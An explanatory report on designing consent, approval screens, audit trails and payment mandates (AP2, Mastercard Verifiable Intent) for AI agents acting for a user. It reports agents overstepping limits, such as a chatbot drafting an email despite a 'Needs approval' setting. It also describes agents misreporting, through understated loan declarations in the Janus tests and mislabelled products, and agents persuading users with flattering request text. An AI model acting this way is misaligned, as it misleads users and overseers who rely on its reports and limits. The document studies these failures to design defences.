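Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, compared people's beliefs about their Google accounts with the accounts themselves. They surveyed 432 people, then invited participants back, and 214 returned and installed a browser extension that read their list of connected apps. Of these, 143 had given at least one outside app access to their account. The survey asked them about up to three of their own apps:

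| Answer about at least one of the apps | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|
| Couldn't remember authorizing it | 33% |
| Hadn't known it could access parts of their account | 49% |
| Wasn't confident of understanding one of its permissions | 31% |
| Considered one of its permissions unnecessary | 61% |

In the first survey, some people said they had never given an app access or weren't sure. Of the 95 of them who came back, 52 had in fact given an app access.

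These grants were technically the same kind of standing consent as Ana's, and the apps had held them for an average of 285 days. The sample was younger than the general population. The 31% is probably too low as a measure of misunderstanding, because people can be confident about something they have misunderstood.

Participants worried most about apps seeing their "personal info", the permission they felt least sure they understood. They worried less about apps that could change their calendar or email, although such apps can do more damage. Balash and colleagues suggest that people assumed Google had vetted the apps. If Ana sees her accounting company's logo above an agent's request, she might likewise assume the company has vetted the agent.

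People also allow too much when the request is in front of them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person made 20 decisions about sharing data, and in five of them the assistant also asked for data it didn't need. Every question came with a warning about this possibility, but 97% of participants still shared unnecessary data at least once.

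Participants shared about 78% of the data they had wrongly judged necessary. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that people believe the agent even when it is mistaken. More surprisingly, participants also shared about 38% of the data they had correctly judged unnecessary. They may have been less careful because the data wasn't really theirs, but the result suggests that understanding a request isn't enough to make people refuse it.

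Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict each person's choices. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the predictions it was most confident about. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no record of the person's earlier decisions, and adding decisions from one to four earlier requests raised that by 10.8 percentage points.

A model like this could spare Ana many prompts, but even its confident predictions would be wrong about once in 18 cases. It also predicts what she would click, including any careless clicks. If software answers for her, the log should record the answer as a prediction, not an approval.

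### What a high approval rate shows

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. This rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless. It would be the same if 3% of the requests were dangerous and users refused exactly those, or if they refused 3% of requests at random.

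Telling these apart requires planting a bad request and seeing who catches it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

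Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention approval fatigue. The testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own files were at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts. Still, a drop from 17% to 5% within the same experiment is good evidence that repetition makes people less attentive to approval prompts.

Yan's participants did much better when they decided every action, but they saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language. The testers had to recognise a dangerous command among many routine ones. Ana would probably do best with few prompts that describe consequences she understands.

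Yan also found that people who had set standing rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them as prompts, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. The two groups didn't see quite the same prompts, because the rules had already settled some actions, but the first figure would still be 54% if every action that never reached a prompt counted as a refusal. The difference is hard to explain, though choosing "ask" may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all of Yan's groups reported high control, so feeling in control is weak evidence that a consent process works.

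Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people engage with plans. This supports asking Ana once, carefully, about the whole reconciliation instead of asking her about each adjustment.

### Ways of asking

The main options differ in when they interrupt her and what she can do in reply:

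| Way of asking | How it would work for Ana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One request at the start | She approves the quarter's work on 1 January | She can't foresee cases like the unpaid December invoice |
| Tiers by consequence | Small adjustments go through and larger ones wait for her | Someone has to sort the actions correctly |
| At the moment of need | The agent asks for purchase orders when it first needs one | The work waits if she is away |
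| On a separate device | Her phone displays the request | She may approve it as casually as any other notification |
| With questions | She can ask why the agent wants the access | The agent writes the answers |

Asking her to approve every adjustment would take ten hours of her time over the quarter, at 40 adjustments a day and ten seconds per approval. If one adjustment in 20 was over $200, a tier that required approval only above that amount would mean asking her twice a day.

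Amounts are easy to sort into tiers, but kinds of action are harder. Yan used a language model to sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting. In a simulation of rules that blocked a whole category, the model let through 14% of the tools in that category and blocked 4% of the tools outside it.

A request also needs to include enough of the agent's earlier actions. An adjustment of $444 looks harmless on a phone, even if it is the ninth for the same invoice. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined effect. For Ana, the screen could add "This brings the corrections to this invoice to $4,000."

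The usual standard for approval on a separate device is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent contacts the authorization server, the server sends the request to Ana's phone, and the agent gets a token only after she approves it. The agent doesn't have to open a browser or wait for her to sit down at a computer. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that CIBA can't keep up with the number of decisions that autonomous agents make. That is a strong objection to approving every action this way, but it has little force against standing consent, where Ana would approve only a few exceptions on her phone.

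Hardt's AAuth adds a *clarification chat*. When the person server shows Ana a request, she can ask a question, and the server passes it to the agent. In Hardt's example, the user asks why the agent needs to write to a calendar. The agent has three ways to respond:

1. It can answer, in this case that it has to create an invitation for the people the user listed.
2. It can replace the request with a new one, for example for read-only access.
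3. It can withdraw the request.

A replacement request must come from the same service and concern the same agent, person and mission, so the agent can't use the chat to substitute an unrelated one. The server must also limit the number of rounds, and Hardt recommends five.

The replacement is the most useful part because it lets Ana get a narrower request without knowing what a scope is. She can ask in the chat, "Do you really need to change my orders?" On an ordinary consent screen, she would have to know which scope to remove.

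### An approval text for Ana

Here is what the accounting company's authorization server might show her on 1 January (the agent's company is invented):

> **Invoice Agent, run by Tallyhand Ltd, wants to reconcile your supplier invoices.**
>
> Without asking you, it can read invoices dated 1 January to 31 March 2027 and the orders and payments that go with them. It can also post adjustments of less than $500 in total for any one invoice, and up to $2,000 a day.
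>
> It must ask you before it posts anything for a supplier whose bank details have changed.
>
> We can't check what it does with supplier data after reading it, or who receives its summary. Tallyhand has promised to use the data only for this work and to send the summary only to your accountant.
>
> Access ends at the end of 31 March, New York time. You can pause or stop it at any time on your home page.
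>
> Allow / Change the limits / Refuse

The text has to include:

- **The company behind the agent**, because Ana is trusting that company with her data.
- **What the agent can do unasked**, with totals as well as limits on single actions.
- **What will make it ask**, so that she notices if a question she expected never comes.
- **Which conditions are only promises.** Her conditions on purpose and on the recipient would otherwise look as solid as the $500 limit.
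- **The end date and how to stop sooner.**

The server could also calculate the total the limits allow. At $2,000 a day for 90 days, the agent could post $180,000 of adjustments. Ana might choose a lower limit after seeing that total.

If the agent asks for more access later, the request should be shorter than the first one. Zhou and Zhang recommend that it explain what additional access the person would be permitting and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

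### When the agent writes the request

If the agent supplies the text that Ana reads, it can make a permission sound safer than it is. Suppose it requests permission to change purchase orders and gives the reason "to keep your orders in step with your invoices". Ana might allow this because it sounds like checking. The accounting service's own description of the permission, "create, change and cancel purchase orders", is much more alarming.

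Hardt requires the person server to make the two kinds of text look different and to attribute the agent's words to the agent. He writes that the agent "chooses the words and gains from being believed". The rule also covers the agent's answers in the clarification chat. If software decides on Ana's behalf, the server must pass the same distinction on to that software.

Labeling the agent's reason is better than hiding it, because the reason may be true and useful. But a label protects only people who notice it, and Balash's participants had forgotten entire apps. Ana's server could also write the main text from the permissions, as in the example above, and put the agent's reason underneath.

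The agent can also distort an approval afterwards. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user approves sending a report to one recipient, and an agent then summarises the approval for another agent. If the summary is only "the user approved sending the report", it omits the limit on who can receive it. They suggest linking each summary to the original approval, so that software can check the limit before acting.

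### What the server signed and what Ana saw

Suppose a bug made the consent screen display a limit of $50 while the server recorded $500. The mission's hashes would still match, because they cover only the server's record. To cover the displayed text, McGuinness's companion draft on consent evidence adds a third hash over a structured version of what the server disclosed to the person.

*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts a fuller record in the access token. The record contains what the server displayed, how the user confirmed it and the server's signature. The signature proves only that the server made this statement about what it displayed, so the paper's description of the record as cryptographic proof of what the user agreed to is too strong. If a faulty browser extension had hidden half the text, or the company had lied about what it displayed,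 the signature would still be valid. Because the record is in the token, every service that receives the token may also be able to read what Ana approved.

A *consent receipt* gives the person a copy of the consent record. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, published a format for these receipts in 2018. A 2023 specification from the standards bodies ISO and IEC distinguishes the record, which the organisation keeps, from the receipt, which it gives the person. If the accounting company emailed Ana a signed receipt on 1 January, it couldn't quietly change the limit in March, because her copy would differ. She could also notice that the screen had displayed $50 but the receipt showed $500.

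The company could still fabricate Ana's approval unless she had to sign the text herself, as with a delegation token or the payment mandates in the next section.

A signature can't show that Ana understood the text. The server could get some evidence of that by asking her a question before she clicks "Allow", such as "What is the most the agent can post in a day without asking you?" Medical researchers give similar short quizzes to people considering joining a study. One question is reasonable for a permission that lasts a quarter, though a quiz before each adjustment would be excessive. If she got the answer wrong, the server could explain the limit again before recording her consent.

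A permission setting is weaker evidence of approval than any of these records. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with a permission set to "Needs approval". When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. Someone who later saw only the setting would conclude that the user had approved the draft.

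### Auditing one adjustment

Ana's firm ordered $1,000 of boxes, but the supplier billed $1,480 and the firm paid it. On 3 March at 14:02, the agent posted a $480 adjustment for invoice 2317, recording the extra amount as a price difference so that the books matched the payment. Ana's accountant wants to know whether she authorized the adjustment.

He first tests whether the adjustment is linked to the task she approved:

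1. He finds the posting in the accounting service's log, along with the token and the signed proof that came with the request.
2. He checks the token's signature, its audience and whether it was valid at 14:02.
3. He checks that the token names Ana's agent and that the agent's key made the proof.
4. He finds the mission that the token refers to and confirms that it was active when the server issued the token. He also checks the token's `authority_hash` against the stored permissions.
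5. He compares the server's record of the approval with Ana's receipt.

Everything matches, so the posting came from her agent under the approval she gave on 1 January. He then tests whether it was within the task:

1. The amount is under $500 and the invoice date is in the quarter.
2. The agent made no other postings for this invoice, and its total for the day was under $2,000.
3. The supplier's bank details hadn't changed.
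4. The order, the invoice and the payment show that the supplier overcharged the firm by $480. The adjustment hid this.

Software could do everything except the last test, which is the one that finds the problem. Even that test's result is uncertain, because Ana let the agent correct small differences in the books and the overcharge was arguably one. The accountant would probably decide that reconciliation is supposed to uncover overcharges, but Ana's approval text doesn't mention them. For the next quarter, Ana could add "Ask me if a supplier charges more than I ordered", which the accounting service could check by comparing the invoice with the order.

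The audit also depends on trustworthy logs. *Janus* (2026) presents a system that stores the evidence for an action before the action takes effect, so nobody can write the justification afterwards. The system ties each approval to the exact proposal the approver saw, and an auditor can verify the log offline with a public key.

The *Janus* tests, in which an agent handled loan requests, also show how a sound log can contain a false statement. The system refused every loan that the agent declared to be over its limit, even when a simulated reviewer approved everything. But it paid four loans in one test and three in another because the declaration understated the amount requested, and the system doesn't check whether a declaration matches its source. Ana's accountant should therefore get the order from the firm's own records and the payment from the bank, rather than rely on the agent's description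 of either.

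## Standing permission to spend: a worked case from payments

Ana also wants an agent to buy printer supplies for her firm. It may spend up to $80 an order and $200 a month from 1 January to 30 June 2027. Spending limits are easier to enforce than most of her other conditions because a dollar is worth the same at every shop, and a bank or card network handles each payment and can refuse it.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

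Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), now at version 0.2, in September 2025. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announces that the company is giving the protocol to an industry association for open standards so that it won't depend on one platform.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a buyer who is present approves the actual basket. A buyer who will be absent signs limits in advance, in two documents called *mandates*. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and the payment mandate covers how much it may pay and with which card or account. A mandate is *open* while it contains only limits and *closed* once it refers to a particular purchase. For Ana, a purchase would go like this:

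1. The agent drafts both open mandates.
2. A *trusted surface*, which is a screen run by ordinary software with no language model, shows them to Ana. She confirms with a fingerprint or similar, and the software signs them with her key. The company that provides the agent can sign instead, if the shop and the payment companies trust it.
3. Weeks later, the agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a statement of its contents and price.
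4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket with its own key, which Ana's open mandates name.
5. The *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against Ana's limits and releases a payment token. The card network may check it too.
6. The shop checks the basket against the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that basket. Each returns a signed receipt.

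The design assumes that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from taking over an agent, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker and uses the limits to cap the damage. The shop receives only the checkout mandate, so it needn't learn that Ana would pay up to $80. If it knew, it could raise its prices to match.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the fields. These matter most for Ana:

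| Field | What it limits | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| `payment.amount_range` | The price of each order | Credential provider, network, payment processor |
| `payment.budget` | The total across all orders under one mandate | The same, using a running total |
| `payment.agent_recurrence` | How often the agent may reuse the mandate | The same, using a record of earlier orders |
| `payment.execution_date` | The first and last dates for paying | The same |
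| `checkout.allowed_merchants` | Which shops | The shop |
| `checkout.line_items` | Which products and how many of each | The shop |
| `title` of a product, `description` of a card | Nothing | Nobody, because these are plain language for people to read |

The last row leaves a gap because Ana reads a product's title, but the shop compares only its identifier. If the agent wrote "Black toner" next to the identifier of a desk lamp, Ana would approve the toner and the shop would accept an order for the lamp.

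The launch version of AP2 relied more on plain language. Its *Intent Mandate*, used when the buyer was absent, included the agent's description of what the user wanted. The mandate could also include product categories and wishes such as being able to return the goods. The shop could read the description and call the user back if several products fitted. Version 0.2 replaced the Intent Mandate with the open mandates. Its schemas have no field for the description and no constraints for categories or returns. This makes the checks more predictable, but Ana can now state less of what she wants.

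### Ana's limits as mandates

Ana's payment mandate for January might look like this (the shop is invented, and the fields for keys and for linking the two mandates are left out):

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range",
     "currency": "USD", "max": 8000},
    {"type": "payment.budget",
     "currency": "USD", "max": 200.00},
    {"type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
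     "frequency": "ON_DEMAND"},
    {"type": "payment.execution_date",
     "not_before": "2027-01-01T00:00:00-05:00",
     "not_after": "2027-01-31T23:59:59-05:00"},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
     "allowed": [{"id": "inkwell", "name": "Inkwell"}]}
  ]
}
```

This mandate covers only January because a budget in AP2 never resets. The recurrence field doesn't help, since `MONTHLY` would make the agent wait a month between orders. Ana therefore needs six mandates, one for each month, though she could sign them all in one sitting. A single mandate with a $1,200 budget would allow the same total spending, but the agent could spend it all in January on 15 orders of $80.

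The two amounts also appear to use different units. The documentation defines `amount_range` in cents, so $80 is 8000 (although one of its own examples uses 100.50). It gives no unit for `budget`, but its example of 1000.00 looks like dollars. If the agent wrote 20000 for the budget, meaning $200 in cents, and the wallet treated the number as dollars, Ana's monthly limit would be $20,000.

"Printer supplies" is harder to express than the amounts. `line_items` requires a list of exact products and quantities, and the agent can't spread that list over several orders. Ana could leave out `line_items` and allow only Inkwell, a shop that mostly sells printer supplies, but then the agent could also buy Inkwell's desk lamps.

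AP2 doesn't fully specify even repeat orders. The recurrence field is meant to let an agent reuse a mandate, but AP2's rules forbid the agent to present another open mandate unless the shop or wallet rejected the previous one. This rule prevents an agent from buying twice on one approval, but read strictly, it would also block Ana's second order of the month.

### Mastercard's version

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is a draft format for the same problem. For an absent buyer it uses three signed layers:

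- **The card layer** comes from the credential provider. It ties the user's card to a key on the user's device and lasts about a year.
- **The user layer** contains the user's limits and names the agent's key. The user's device signs it, and it lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
- **The agent layer** contains the final purchase and lasts about five minutes. The agent signs it in two halves, and sends the payment details to the card network and the basket to the shop. A shared fingerprint shows that the halves belong together.

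In Mastercard's example, a user asks for "a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Software can check the amount, the payee and the shop. Product name, brand, colour and size are included for information, so describing the racket as blue wouldn't by itself stop the agent from buying a red one.

Visa's interface for agent purchases also combines the two kinds of field. Each mandate has an amount above which to decline, an end time and a description.

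The 30-day maximum would affect Ana more than the others. Her permission runs for 181 days, so she would have to sign seven times, the last for a single day. That is a nuisance, but a permission she had forgotten would end within a month.

### Variable recurring payments

The UK has a simpler arrangement that doesn't involve AI. With a *variable recurring payment* (VRP), a customer lets a company take payments of varying size from their bank account. The customer logs in to the bank once and agrees to a maximum for each payment and a maximum for each period, such as a month. The company can then request payments while the customer is away, and the bank refuses any payment that would exceed either limit.

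If Ana banked in the UK, a single VRP consent could set limits of £80 a payment and £200 a month for six months. Her bank would track the monthly total and reset it, which it can do reliably because every payment under the consent comes from an account it controls. In AP2, the parties that check a budget may each see only some of the orders, so one of them, most naturally the wallet, has to keep the total.

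But the bank receives only an amount and a payee, so it can't tell whether a payment is for toner or a desk lamp. AP2's checkout mandate at least makes that distinction possible for exact products. VRPs are also less widely available than cards. The UK's competition regulator required the largest banks to support them for transfers between a customer's own accounts, but payments to shops and other businesses depend on commercial agreements.

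AP2 has fields for the companies that start bank payments, so in principle an agent could use both. The shop would check the basket and the bank would check the amounts.

### Four purchases

Here is what happens to four orders at Inkwell in January, whichever system enforces Ana's two limits:

| Date | Order | Charge | Result | Total for January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Black toner | $64 | Allowed | $64 |
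| 14 January | Printer drum for $74, plus $9 delivery | $83 | Refused, because it is over $80 | $64 |
| 20 January | Colour ink | $78 | Allowed | $142 |
| 27 January | Paper and labels | $62 | Refused, because the total would be $204 | $142 |

The limit applies to the whole charge, including the delivery fee, though Ana may have been thinking of the shelf price. The agent can try the fourth order again on 1 February, when the total returns to zero.

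The agent can spend at most $200 × 6 = $1,200. It could spend $400 of that in two days by using up January's limit on the 31st and February's on the 1st. Both figures hold even if someone takes over the agent completely, provided that the bank or wallet counts correctly. Ana's daily limit on adjustments also capped the amounts, but she learns more from the $1,200 figure because it is money she could lose, while an adjustment only changes her books.

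### "Only when we are running low"

Suppose Ana adds that the agent may buy supplies only when the firm is running low. Neither the shop nor the bank knows how much toner she has. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) explain in *Verifiable Intent* that the constraints in Mastercard's format describe the transaction, such as the product and the price, and don't cover the conditions around it. They propose a new family of constraints for outside facts, such as whether a trading venue is open.

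Ana's printer could report the toner level that her condition depends on. The firm prints 40 pages a day and delivery takes five days, so it needs 200 pages in reserve, which is 10% of a 2,000-page cartridge. The rule could allow the agent to order black toner only with a signed reading from the printer that shows less than 10% remaining.

AP2 lets anyone define a new constraint like this one, with a name, a format and a method for checking it. But a shop or wallet that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed. The purchase then stops, or Ana has to approve it herself. This is safe, but until enough companies support the new constraint, adding it to her standing permission would mean she has to approve each order again.

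The printer's toner reading also doesn't include the three spare cartridges in the cupboard, so a wallet could confirm that the reading was genuine and below 10% even though the firm had enough toner for months. Someone could keep a stock list, but the rule would then depend on people updating it whenever they took a cartridge.

### "Nothing wasteful"

Ana's last condition is that the agent should buy nothing wasteful. Software could check a stand-in, such as a maximum cost per page. The $64 toner costs 3.2 cents a page. A $38 cartridge that prints 1,000 pages costs 3.8 cents a page, so it is more wasteful despite its lower price. A limit of 3.5 cents would correctly allow the toner and block the cartridge.

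It would also make mistakes. If Ana planned to replace the printer in March, the small cartridge would be the better purchase, because she would throw away half of the large one. The colour ink from 20 January would be a waste if nobody in the firm prints in colour, even if its cost per page was low. Somebody could add a rule for each of these cases, but only after thinking of the case.

Fixed rules can't check any further than this. A language model could check each order against Ana's words, as Hardt's person server does for missions, and it would probably catch the colour ink if it were told what the firm prints. But its result would be an interpretation of her wishes, which the shop and the bank couldn't verify from the signed limits.

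### When Ana wants her money back

In February, Ana finds the $78 of colour ink next to two unopened sets. The order was within every limit she signed. In a report on agent payments, Mastercard describes this problem, saying that a payment can be technically authorized even when it is unclear whether the agent did what the user intended.

The mandates would help Ana if the agent had broken a limit. In the dispute examples from AP2's launch, an agent buys an item that exceeds the signed budget, and comparing the mandate with the order shows the discrepancy. For the colour ink, the same comparison helps the shop, since it shows that she authorized purchases of this kind.

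Version 0.2 sets out how to check the signatures and fingerprints in a dispute, but leaves the decision to others. Mastercard's format also excludes dispute resolution. That leaves the ordinary card rules, which fit this case badly:

- **Unauthorised use.** US law limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but this doesn't cover someone who had authority to use the card. Ana gave the agent that authority.
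- **Goods that never arrived.** The ink arrived.
- **Goods not as described.** The ink matches its description. Marqeta, a card processor, summarises Visa's rule for these disputes, under which the cardholder also has to return the goods or show why that wasn't possible.

Ana's best chance is an ordinary return. The shop's signed statement of the basket can include its returns policy, and the policy in AP2's sample allows 30 days. She could also complain to the company that runs the agent, but whether it owes her anything depends on its terms. A VRP would leave her worse off, because bank transfers have no equivalent of a card chargeback for disappointing goods. The rule that UK banks must refund unauthorised payments wouldn't help her, because she authorised this one.

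For $78, that may be acceptable. If agents regularly bought things that people had technically allowed but didn't want, it would be fairer for the agent's company to bear some of the cost, because it is best placed to improve the agent's choices. Payment networks could write this into their rules, but they would need a way to tell whether the agent had chosen badly or the customer had changed her mind.

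### Email and documents

AP2's documentation suggests that the same model of signed mandates could be used for other kinds of action. An email mandate could contain a list of recipients, an end date and a maximum of 20 messages a day, and the mail provider could check all three. Other features of payments would be harder to reproduce:

- **A common unit.** Two $40 orders cost as much as one $80 order. Twenty routine emails may do no harm, while a single one could send Ana's customer list to a competitor, so a limit on the number of messages says little about the possible damage.
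- **A maximum loss.** Ana can calculate that the agent will spend at most $1,200. She has no similar figure for a mailbox.
- **A company that has to take part.** Money doesn't leave her account unless the bank moves it. A mail provider can refuse to send a message, but once the agent has read a document it can copy the text anywhere.
- **A second signature.** A shop states what it is selling and for how much before Ana pays. The recipient of an email doesn't confirm its contents beforehand, so a check has to rely on the agent's description or examine the message itself.
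- **Refunds.** The shop can take back the ink and return $78, but nobody can make a competitor forget a customer list.
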